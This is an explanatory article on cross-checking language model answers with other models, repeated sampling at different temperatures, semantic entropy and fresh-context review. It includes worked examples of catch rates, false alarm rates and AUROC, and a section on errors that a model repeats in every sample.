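# Cross-checking a language model's answers with other models, resampling and separated reasoning

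## What cross-checking is and how its success is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, solve problems and write code. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as smoothly as the right ones. Cross-checking is a family of methods that use only language models to find wrong answers when the correct answer isn't available. These methods are inexpensive to run and apply to almost any question, but the checker is also a language model and may get the same questions wrong.

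In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. The output was "03-07", or 3 July. Kalai could see at once that this was wrong because his birthday is in autumn, but a stranger could not have told from the date alone.

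### Three checks on one date

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question again. A language model picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Each answer is called a sample, and at temperatures above zero, repeated samples can differ. Two more attempts at the birthday question gave "15-06" and "01-01". At most one of the three dates can be right, so the disagreement alone is a reason to doubt 3 July. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score that groups samples by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. The score is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The researchers warn that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. A wrong date that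 appeared in all three attempts, for example, would pass the check.

A user can also ask a different model for the birthday, or show it "03-07" and ask whether that is right. Kalai and his co-authors tried the first approach by asking three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. The disagreement showed that there were errors but not what the correct answer was. Commercial products now do something similar. According to Thomson Reuters, Perplexity's Model Council sends each query to three models and has a fourth combine their answers.

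The remaining check is to review the answer outside the conversation that produced it. A model's context is all the text it works from, including earlier messages and its own earlier output. If the user asks "are you sure?" in the same chat, the date "03-07" and everything that led up to it are still in the context. To get a fresh context, the user opens a new session and supplies only the question and the date. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines the method as review in a session with no access to the production history. The reviewer can be the same model or another one. Many models also write out their intermediate steps before the final answer, in what is called a reasoning trace, so the user has to decide whether to show the reviewer the trace or only the date.

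The solver is the model that produced the answer, and a judge is a model asked whether a given answer is correct. In many papers, the judge is called a verifier, reviewer or monitor.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

To measure how well a check works, researchers need an answer key, which the check's users don't have. They run the solver on questions with known answers, keep the key from the checker, and compare the checker's verdicts with the key. The two most important measures are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the check rejects or flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that it rejects or flags. Both are needed, since a checker that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

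Take 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a judge with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The judge rejects 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the correct ones. It accepts 720 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers is 90%, up from 80%. (The ten-point difference goes by the name of verifier gain.) The judge has raised 200 flags, and 80 of them are false alarms. In general, if the solver's accuracy is a, the catch rate c and the false alarm rate f, then

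accuracy among accepted answers = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)].

The same judge's flags are much less reliable when the solver is better. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge catches 30 of them and rejects 95 correct answers, so about three in four flags are false alarms. In practice the catch rate is likely to fall too, because *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges have more trouble detecting the errors of strong solvers than those of weak ones.

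A judge that catches more errors may also raise more false alarms. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, changed the page numbers in real legal citations so that the cited pages no longer supported the claims. Errors that experimenters insert like this are called planted errors. The judges received the text of the cited page. On court opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the altered citations but also flagged 34.9% of the valid ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5% of the altered citations and flagged 4.1% of the valid ones.

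With both pairs of rates applied to the 1,000-answer example, accuracy among accepted answers is about 87% for GPT-4o and 86% for Opus, but GPT-4o flags roughly 400 answers and Opus flags 106. Someone who has to follow up every flag by hand would probably prefer Opus. If a missed error would do serious harm, they might put up with GPT-4o's extra flags, because it lets through 79 wrong answers, compared with 127 for Opus.

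### Converting published rates

Papers define "positive" differently. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a positive is an answer that the judge accepts. Verma uses the term for an error that the judge detects. A false positive rate of 10% therefore means that the judge catches 90% of errors in the first paper, and that it wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers in the second.

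The terms sensitivity and specificity need the same care. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity for the chance that a judge accepts a correct answer and specificity for the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The paper mainly warns against reporting the share of answers a judge accepts as if it were the solver's accuracy. One of its illustrative judges accepts 30% of wrong answers, so a solver that was always wrong would appear to score 30%. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge accepts 800 answers, which matches the true accuracy of 80% only because the 80 wrong answers it accepts offset the 80 correct answers it rejects.

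| Work | A "positive" is | Catch rate equals | False alarm rate equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | an accepted answer | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | an accepted answer | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | an answer judged correct | specificity | 1 − sensitivity |
| Verma | a detected error | recall | false positive rate |

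Many checks produce a score instead of a verdict, for example a measure of how widely the sampled birthdays vary. The user must choose a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect, and each threshold gives a different pair of rates. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score performs without fixing a threshold. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, a yes-or-no judge has an AUROC of (1 + c − f)/2, which is 0.75 for the judge in the example.

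That 0.75 stays the same if the number of wrong answers falls from 200 to 50, but the share of false alarms among the flags rises from 40% to 76%. Medical statisticians know this problem well, and *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a clinical prediction paper, reports a second measure alongside AUROC because of it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), an early paper on scoring the spread of samples, words the definition of AUROC in reverse, so that the correct answer gets the higher uncertainty score. Taken literally, that wording would give a useful score an AUROC below 0.5.

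All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI systems on theoretical physics problems, the graders first marked several answers from OpenAI's model Astra as wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Correcting those errors showed that Astra's answers were right. A faulty key distorts both rates, because a judge is counted as raising a false alarm when it rightly rejects a wrong answer that matches the key, and as missing an error when it accepts a correct answer that the key contradicts. The distortion probably grows as solvers improve, since real errors become rarer while the mistakes in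 the key remain.

### Comparing answers and judging them

Checking an answer can mean either comparing or judging. In comparing, each model solves the problem independently, and the user or a program checks whether the answers match. In judging, the checker reads a proposed answer and evaluates it. A second model can be used for either, while resampling is a form of comparing and review in a fresh context is a form of judging.

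Judging has an advantage when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Zhou and colleagues mention factorization, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them to check is trivial. Birthdays lack this advantage, because a model needs some knowledge of the real date to have good reason to reject 3 July. Comparing answers can still work for birthdays, since two unrelated guesses seldom land on the same day. It works less well on multiple-choice questions, where two models guessing blindly among four options agree a quarter of the time.

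Comparing answers also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The researchers' method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested both procedures on small open models, using pairs in which the checker was at least five percentage points more accurate than the solver. Comparing the two models' answers gave an average AUROC of 0.756 on multiple-choice exam questions and 0.898 on school mathematics problems. Asking the checker whether the solver's answer was correct, and using its probability of "Yes" as the score, gave 0.518 and 0.603. This is serious evidence against that way of judging,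 but there are two reasons not to generalize much from it. The checker couldn't reason before answering, whereas Lu's and Zhou's teams have their judges write out their reasoning first. Using a more accurate checker also helps answer comparison, because the checker's own answer is more often right.

Some experiments on judges do not involve cross-checking, because they give the judge the reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small models the question, the solver's work and the reference answer, and the best model reached the right verdict 89.55% of the time. That figure does not show how many errors the same models would catch without the reference answer.

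### When a check adds information

A check adds information only where the checker's errors differ from the solver's. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares this to independent auditing among people and separates two kinds of independence. A reviewer may be independent because it has not seen the original conversation or because it is a different model, and it can be independent in one way without the other.

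A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the solver accepts all 1,000 answers, so accuracy stays at 80%. Rejecting answers by coin flip produces mistakes quite unlike the solver's, but it keeps about 400 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so accuracy is still 80%. Different mistakes are therefore not enough to raise accuracy, and the checker also has to reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

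Cross-checking can miss an error when two models make the same one. Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. Two other companies' assistants did no better. If any two of these systems had agreed on 2, each would have confirmed the other's error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which one model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that a second model consistently repeated the error on only 9.6% of them. That figure comes from a single pair of models. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that two models share more often than chance predicts, may be more common in other pairs.

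Gorbett and Jana seem to have found such a case. They also scored each answer by how improbable it was under the second model. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, this score had an AUROC of 0.42 on trivia questions, which is worse than guessing. A measure of the solver's own uncertainty reached 0.847 with the same pair. They attribute the failure to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge. That is plausible, though equal accuracy alone does not prove that two models miss the same questions.

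Other ways of checking avoid the difficulty by using evidence from outside the models. A programmer can run generated code against tests, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, and a public record could confirm Kalai's birthday. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented, and Verma notes that database lookups can catch most such inventions. But a lookup cannot establish whether a real case supports the claim a lawyer cites it for, so a person or a model still has to read the case and judge.

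## Sampling the same model again at different temperatures

At each step of writing an answer, a language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The entries are words or pieces of words, known as tokens. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw then picks the next token. Temperature enters through this formula. If option i has the score s_i and the temperature is T, the probability of option i is

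p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where the sum runs over all the options. Take three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The top option gets 87% of the probability at T = 0.5, 67% at T = 1 and 56% at T = 1.5. Over the same range, the share of the bottom option grows from under 2% to 15%. The ranking never changes, but a higher temperature moves the options closer together, and at an extremely high temperature each of the three would get a third.

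At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the top option instead. Running a question again at T = 0 therefore gives the same answer, apart from occasional differences due to rounding in the hardware. This agreement is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that three possible birthdays have scores of 0.1, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 36%, 32% and 32%, which is close to a blind guess. Ten runs at T = 0 would still all give the first date, just as they would if its probability at T = 1 were 99%.

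Sampling at a higher temperature can distinguish these two cases, but it also produces more disagreement when the top answer is right. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, five samples all land on the top option 49% of the time at T = 0.5, 13% at T = 1 and 6% at T = 1.5. If the top option is correct, a rule that flags any disagreement would raise a false alarm about half the time at T = 0.5 and nearly always at T = 1.5. The problem is smaller for well-known facts, which have much more lopsided scores. Still, a threshold that suits one temperature will usually not suit another.

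### The cross-temperature test

*Cross-Temperature Hallucination Testing for Sanity Checks*, an undated web page of prompting advice, describes a trick from the days of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The user asks a question once at a low temperature and once at a high one, and treats a disagreement as a warning. The model dates the first Moon landing to 1969 at both temperatures. If the user asks what year humans landed on Mars, which has never happened, the two answers will often differ. The page notes that a wrong answer sometimes stays the same at both temperatures, and suggests asking a smaller model in that case.

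A fuller version of the test has four steps:

1. Generate the answer to be checked at a temperature of 0 or slightly above.
2. Generate several more answers to the same question at a higher temperature, each in a separate run.
3. Decide for each of these samples whether it means the same as the first answer.
4. Take the share that disagrees as the score, and flag the answer if the score is above a threshold.

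If the first answer is 3 July and two of five samples repeat it, the score is 0.6. Generating the first answer at a low temperature keeps random slips out of the answer the user will rely on. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *Monte Carlo Temperature* to compare several ways of scoring samples. They graded an answer generated at T = 0.1 and tried to use five other samples to predict whether it was correct.

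### Majority voting

Repeated samples can also be combined by voting. The model works through the problem several times at a temperature above zero, and a program extracts the final answers and selects the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, introduced the method in 2022, and it is usually called "self-consistency". With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. Voting works here because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct attempts reach the same number.

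Wang's team used voting to get better answers, but a vote can also serve as a check. If seven of ten samples agree, the winning answer has a share of 0.7, and the user can reject any winner below a chosen share. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tested a rule of this kind on trivia questions, withholding the answer when the samples disagreed. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 2.1% of questions, but the rule also withheld correct answers to 21.5% of questions. The table shows approximate catch rates and false alarm rates for six models, calculated from the paper's counts.

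| Model | Reduction in wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 49% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 73% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. This suggests that the rule is stricter with some models than with others, and not necessarily better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. When a model's samples vary a lot, the rule withholds many of its answers, both correct and wrong. With the smallest Qwen model, it withheld nearly three quarters of the correct answers. A user who can adjust the required level of agreement could probably get a more tolerable balance between withholding wrong answers and keeping correct ones.

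Some published methods called self-consistency need an answer key. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) drew nine samples per question at random temperatures and took a majority vote. Each vote depended on how closely the sample resembled the known correct answer, so the procedure measures how often a model is right but cannot check an answer when the correct one is unknown.

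### SelfCheckGPT

Voting requires final answers that a program can match, such as numbers. A biography or a paragraph of explanation has no single final answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales dealt with this in 2023 with *SelfCheckGPT*, which compares a main response with several samples and scores how well the samples support it. In the version that Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, used, the score is

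S = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i B(y_i, ŷ).

Here ŷ is the main answer, generated by taking the most likely token at every step, y_1 to y_N are the samples, and B measures textual similarity. This is the cross-temperature test, except that it measures how much the answers agree instead of only whether they agree. If five samples have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 to the main answer, the average is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

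Similar wording is a weak sign that two sentences agree on the facts, since sentences that give different years for the same event can be almost identical. Manakul and his co-authors also tried asking a language model whether each sample supported a given sentence of the main response. They tested their methods on short biographies written by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences contained an error. On a measure of precision where random guessing scores 73.0, textual similarity scored 82.0 and asking a language model scored 93.4.

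### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the samples vary in meaning and does not require a main answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024 to longer texts and to models whose probabilities are not available.

The method begins by drawing several samples at a temperature above zero. It then sorts them into clusters, placing two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together, because the question supplies what the short answer leaves out. In the 2023 paper a small model trained to recognize implication did the sorting, and it agreed with human labels on 92.7% of pairs from one set of questions and 95.5% from another. Finally the method computes the entropy of the clusters,

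H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of the samples in cluster c.

Suppose that ten samples split into groups of seven, two and one. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Entropy is measured in nats here because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, but merging the two that mean Paris into one cluster lowers it to 0.33.

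Some implementations add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster, while others just count the answers. The choice seems to matter little. Gao and colleagues tried both methods on two open seven-billion-parameter models and four sets of questions, and the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.003.

The number of samples matters more, because additional samples turn up new meanings. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured this with GPT-4o on 175 programming problems, grouping programs that behave alike. For the same model and problems, the average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, so scores from different numbers of samples aren't directly comparable. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts every score between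 0 and 1. The seven, two and one split then scores 0.35.

The early results were good. Farquhar's team reported an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set. In Gao's comparison, semantic entropy ranged from 0.767 to 0.864, against 0.612 to 0.746 for the version of SelfCheckGPT based on textual similarity. Results on newer models have been worse. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sampled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven tasks, and standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.624. With GPT-4.1-mini the range was 0.454 to 0.631, so on many of the tasks the score was no better than guessing.

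The immediate cause is that, across their seven tasks, between 39% and 99% of the wrong answers came from questions on which all the samples fell into one cluster, so the entropy was zero. The model repeats some of these errors every time, but in other cases the clustering may have merged answers that differed. Pawar's team represented each answer as a list of numbers and merged answers whose lists were similar enough, and they point out that one misread digit on a cheque barely changes the overall meaning of an answer. When they used the degree of similarity directly, without clusters, the AUROC with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.500 to 0.774 for reading cheques and from 0.492 to 0.750 for summaries of financial texts. The samples must therefore have differed in some informative way that the clusters hid. The same change helped much less with GPT-4.1-mini, where the AUROC was 0.581 on cheques and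 0.468 on summaries.

### Which temperature detects errors best

If the temperature is too low, the samples are copies of one another. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* notes that ordinary sampling often produces duplicates on short factual questions, and gets better and steadier scores by searching systematically for several likely answers instead of drawing them at random. *HACK* (2025) found that more of the Mistral models' wrong answers passed as certain when the samples were drawn at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. If the temperature is too high, the answers vary for reasons unrelated to whether the model has the relevant knowledge. The best setting is probably somewhere in between, but experiments have given different results about where.

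*Semantic Uncertainty* got its best results at T = 0.5. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's detection score rose steadily with temperature, from 0.548 at T = 0.3 to 0.699 at T = 1 and 0.773 at T = 1.4. Cecere and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on both the model and the questions. For the open model Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on trivia and 0.3 on arithmetic word problems. For a smaller Falcon model, it was 1.0 on the same trivia.

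As Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2, the answers generally became more varied, but the AUROC did not consistently improve. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC of their trained classifier rose from 0.634 at T = 0.5 to 0.706 at T = 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range.

The ambiguous questions may partly explain why the experiments disagree. The number of jurors in a criminal trial, for example, depends on the jurisdiction, so the accepted answers to one question include 6, 7, 12 and 15. A higher temperature can bring out more of these correct answers, and a method that treats variety as a sign of error will then raise more false alarms. On HotpotQA, by contrast, the share of questions with only one cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the classifier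 more disagreement to use. This explanation fits AmbigQA only loosely, because the share of single clusters there did not fall steadily with temperature.

The experiments also measure different things. Pawar's figures come from a classifier that combines the spread of meanings with the probabilities of individual tokens, while the *Inv-Entropy* figures are for semantic entropy alone. The spread of meanings and the token probabilities may respond differently to temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common software, including OpenAI's interface, reports token probabilities for T = 1, whatever temperature produced the text. Raising the temperature therefore changes which tokens appear in the samples but doesn't flatten their reported probabilities, while counts of distinct answers reflect the full effect of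 the change.

Other experiments also vary the temperature of the answer being checked. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, trained detectors on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and found that they worked better on answers generated at higher temperatures. This test involved no resampling, and higher temperatures may add random errors that may be easier to detect. The result therefore does not justify raising the temperature of the comparison samples while keeping the answer's temperature low.

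Chance probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Pawar's question sets have about 200 items or fewer, and on each set the best method's confidence interval overlaps with at least one other method's. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used 300 questions. It sampled five completions after each step of a reasoning trace and checked whether their entropy fell at every step. Traces that passed were correct more often than those that failed, by 23.1 percentage points at T = 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The paper says that low temperatures understate uncertainty, but its largest gap is at the lowest temperature. The gap doesn't rise or fall steadily with temperature, which looks more like noise than evidence that any setting works better.

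Together, these results do not support a universal best temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues similarly conclude that rules of thumb that fix the temperature give unreliable confidence scores, and that fitting a single temperature to the task improves them. But fitting requires questions with known answers, and someone checking answers without a key may not have any that resemble their own questions.

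### Mixing temperatures

Cecere and colleagues propose to avoid choosing a single temperature by drawing each sample at a different one. With five samples they use 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, and then apply semantic entropy or another score as usual. On average, this fell 3.77% short of the best single temperature for each combination of model and questions, chosen with hindsight. The fixed temperature that had done best on other models and questions fell short by 5.34%, and a fixed temperature picked at random by 5.85%.

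Where the ideal AUROC is 0.80, these shortfalls correspond to about 0.770 for mixing and 0.757 for the best fixed temperature. The gain is small, but mixing requires no samples beyond those the check already needs. Mixing also beat a random fixed temperature in 72% of cases, so it mainly protects against a poor choice of temperature. The experiment used four open models from 2023 and 2024 and temperatures up to 1.0.

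*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) makes a larger claim for mixing temperatures. The researchers gave mathematics, programming and reasoning problems to four small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, generating 1,024 attempts at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2 and one attempt at T = 0. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher with all the temperatures combined than with T = 0.6 alone. Drawing more samples did not explain the gain in the case they tested. One of the models reached more correct final answers with 13,312 attempts at a single temperature, but the additional successes were judged to be lucky guesses after a review of its reasoning.

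This result does not show that mixing temperatures gives a better check, because the paper used an answer key to identify the correct attempts. In its main example, a problem about the zeros of a trigonometric function, two of 1,024 attempts were right at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. A difference that small could easily be chance. If the true rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 attempts would still have no successes about 13% of the time. More importantly, two correct answers among a thousand wrong ones will lose any vote. Average accuracy, which is a better guide to how a vote would turn out, was nearly the same at all temperatures.

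Wu and colleagues describe a procedure that works without an answer key. At each temperature they keep sampling until at least 80% of the answers agree, and they require the most common answer to be the same at every temperature. A question that passes counts as easy and gets no further samples, which reduced computation by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model. This would be a very strict cross-temperature test if it were used to check answers, but Wu's team use it only to decide when to stop sampling, and they acknowledge that a model's most common answer is not always correct.

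### When the temperature cannot be changed

All of these experiments depend on being able to set the temperature, but developers of reasoning models have often removed that option. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 for o1, the reasoning model it previewed in September 2024. Anthropic's extended thinking mode, which arrived with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, didn't let users change the temperature either. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, users could set the temperature only with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's documentation. The rules differ between models and change with new releases, so users need to check them for the model they are using.

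When the temperature is fixed at 1, the user cannot get the low-temperature answer that the cross-temperature test starts with. Resampling is still possible because repeated runs at T = 1 can still differ, and voting, SelfCheckGPT's comparison and semantic entropy all work on those samples. T = 1 is an ordinary setting for these methods. Pawar and colleagues used it by default, and it is the usual default for programs that call a model over the internet. The user can treat one run as the answer and compare it with the others, but this loses some protection against a random slip in that first run.

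Rewording the question is another source of variation. *Inv-Entropy* perturbs the question as well as sampling repeated answers. Its score hardly changed with temperature, staying between 0.754 and 0.800 from T = 0.3 to T = 1.4, while semantic entropy varied by more than 0.2. Altinisik and colleagues use rewording to train models to check themselves. A stronger model writes a related question by rephrasing the original, asking about something that follows from the answer, or shifting the time frame. The model being trained answers this question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original again with the new exchange in view. A judge compares the model's two answers to the original question.

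After training on such examples, the best-scoring version of Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 10.1% of the trivia questions and withheld correct answers to 6.1%. It withheld far fewer correct answers than the rule based on disagreeing samples, which withheld 21.5%, but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. If a user rewords a question by hand and changes its meaning, the two answers may differ and both be right.

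## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

A language model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, as a person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia would. Researchers call such errors self-consistent, and resampling cannot find them. If all ten samples contain the same wrong answer, the vote is unanimous and the semantic entropy is zero, as they would be if all ten contained the same correct answer.

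One likely cause of a repeated error is a widespread misconception. If a false belief appears more often than its correction in a model's training text, the model may repeat the false belief. Another likely cause is that the model misreads the question the same way each time. For example, a model given a famous riddle with one detail changed may always answer the familiar version. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training are possible causes, but they did not test either explanation.

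Drawing more samples helps very little with these errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q, then all n samples contain it with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.99, the samples all contain the wrong answer 90% of the time with ten samples and 82% with twenty, and a single different answer would be outvoted anyway. At q = 0.6, the samples will rarely be unanimous, but the wrong answer will usually win the vote, and adding samples makes that more likely.

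Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained by a model's stable preferences among them. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and compared the result with a run they had held back. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from students who wrote their own prompts, so differences between prompts may explain some of the rest. Most wrong consensus therefore seems to come from a stable preference for one wrong answer to a given question, though the analysis does not explain where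 that preference comes from.

### Four kinds of detector

To collect self-consistent errors, Tan's team generated one answer to each question at T = 0 and fifteen more at T = 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent only if all sixteen had the same meaning. The questions covered trivia and science. The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

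Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, meaning wrong answers that changed between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, which repeated in every sample, stayed about level or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 80 errors that vary and 20 that repeat, and a larger one makes 20 of each, a method that perfectly detected variation would catch 80% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the larger model's.

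The researchers then tried four kinds of detector on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The second, P(True), is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is true. The third is semantic entropy. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect errors from the model's internal activity. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets, with the probe trained on one set and tested on the other.

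| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.191 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.123 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 | 0.419 |
| Probe | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.138 |

Semantic entropy falls furthest, to slightly worse than guessing, and the definition of a self-consistent error makes this almost inevitable. Suppose that every wrong answer has zero entropy and a share v of the correct answers has positive entropy. A wrong answer then never scores higher than a correct one, and the two tie with probability 1 − v. If ties count as half, the AUROC is (1 − v)/2, or 0.463 when about 7% of the correct answers vary.

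The other three results are more informative because those detectors don't depend on variation between samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors must resemble correct answers in other ways too. The probe held up best, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

### Newer models and reasoning

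The models in that experiment date from 2024. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI released in April 2025, by having 53 students draw 50 samples per question. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A rule that accepted answers at this level of agreement would have had a catch rate of about 29% and a false alarm rate of about 17%. Ding notes that a few questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so the true figures may be somewhat better.

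A smaller test on Anthropic's models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers at that level of agreement were wrong.

Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A model that favours a certain position in the list can repeat a wrong letter in every sample. Shuffling the options exposes this error, which plain resampling misses.

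Ding did not study models trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, since users can switch their reasoning on and off. He drew eight samples per problem and calculated how likely two wrong samples were to give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, this chance is

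C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If four of six wrong samples give 12 and the other two give 15, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Switching reasoning on raised the average C in all ten combinations of model and question set, typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model on competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The increase persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

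But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Someone using a reasoning model will get fewer wrong answers, but each one is more likely to recur when they resample.

Agreement was still a useful score overall. For the smaller model with reasoning on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 on those mathematics problems and 0.805 on the other four question sets. Althoubi also tried giving more weight in the vote to samples with signs of confidence, such as high token probabilities. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set significantly beat an ordinary majority vote.

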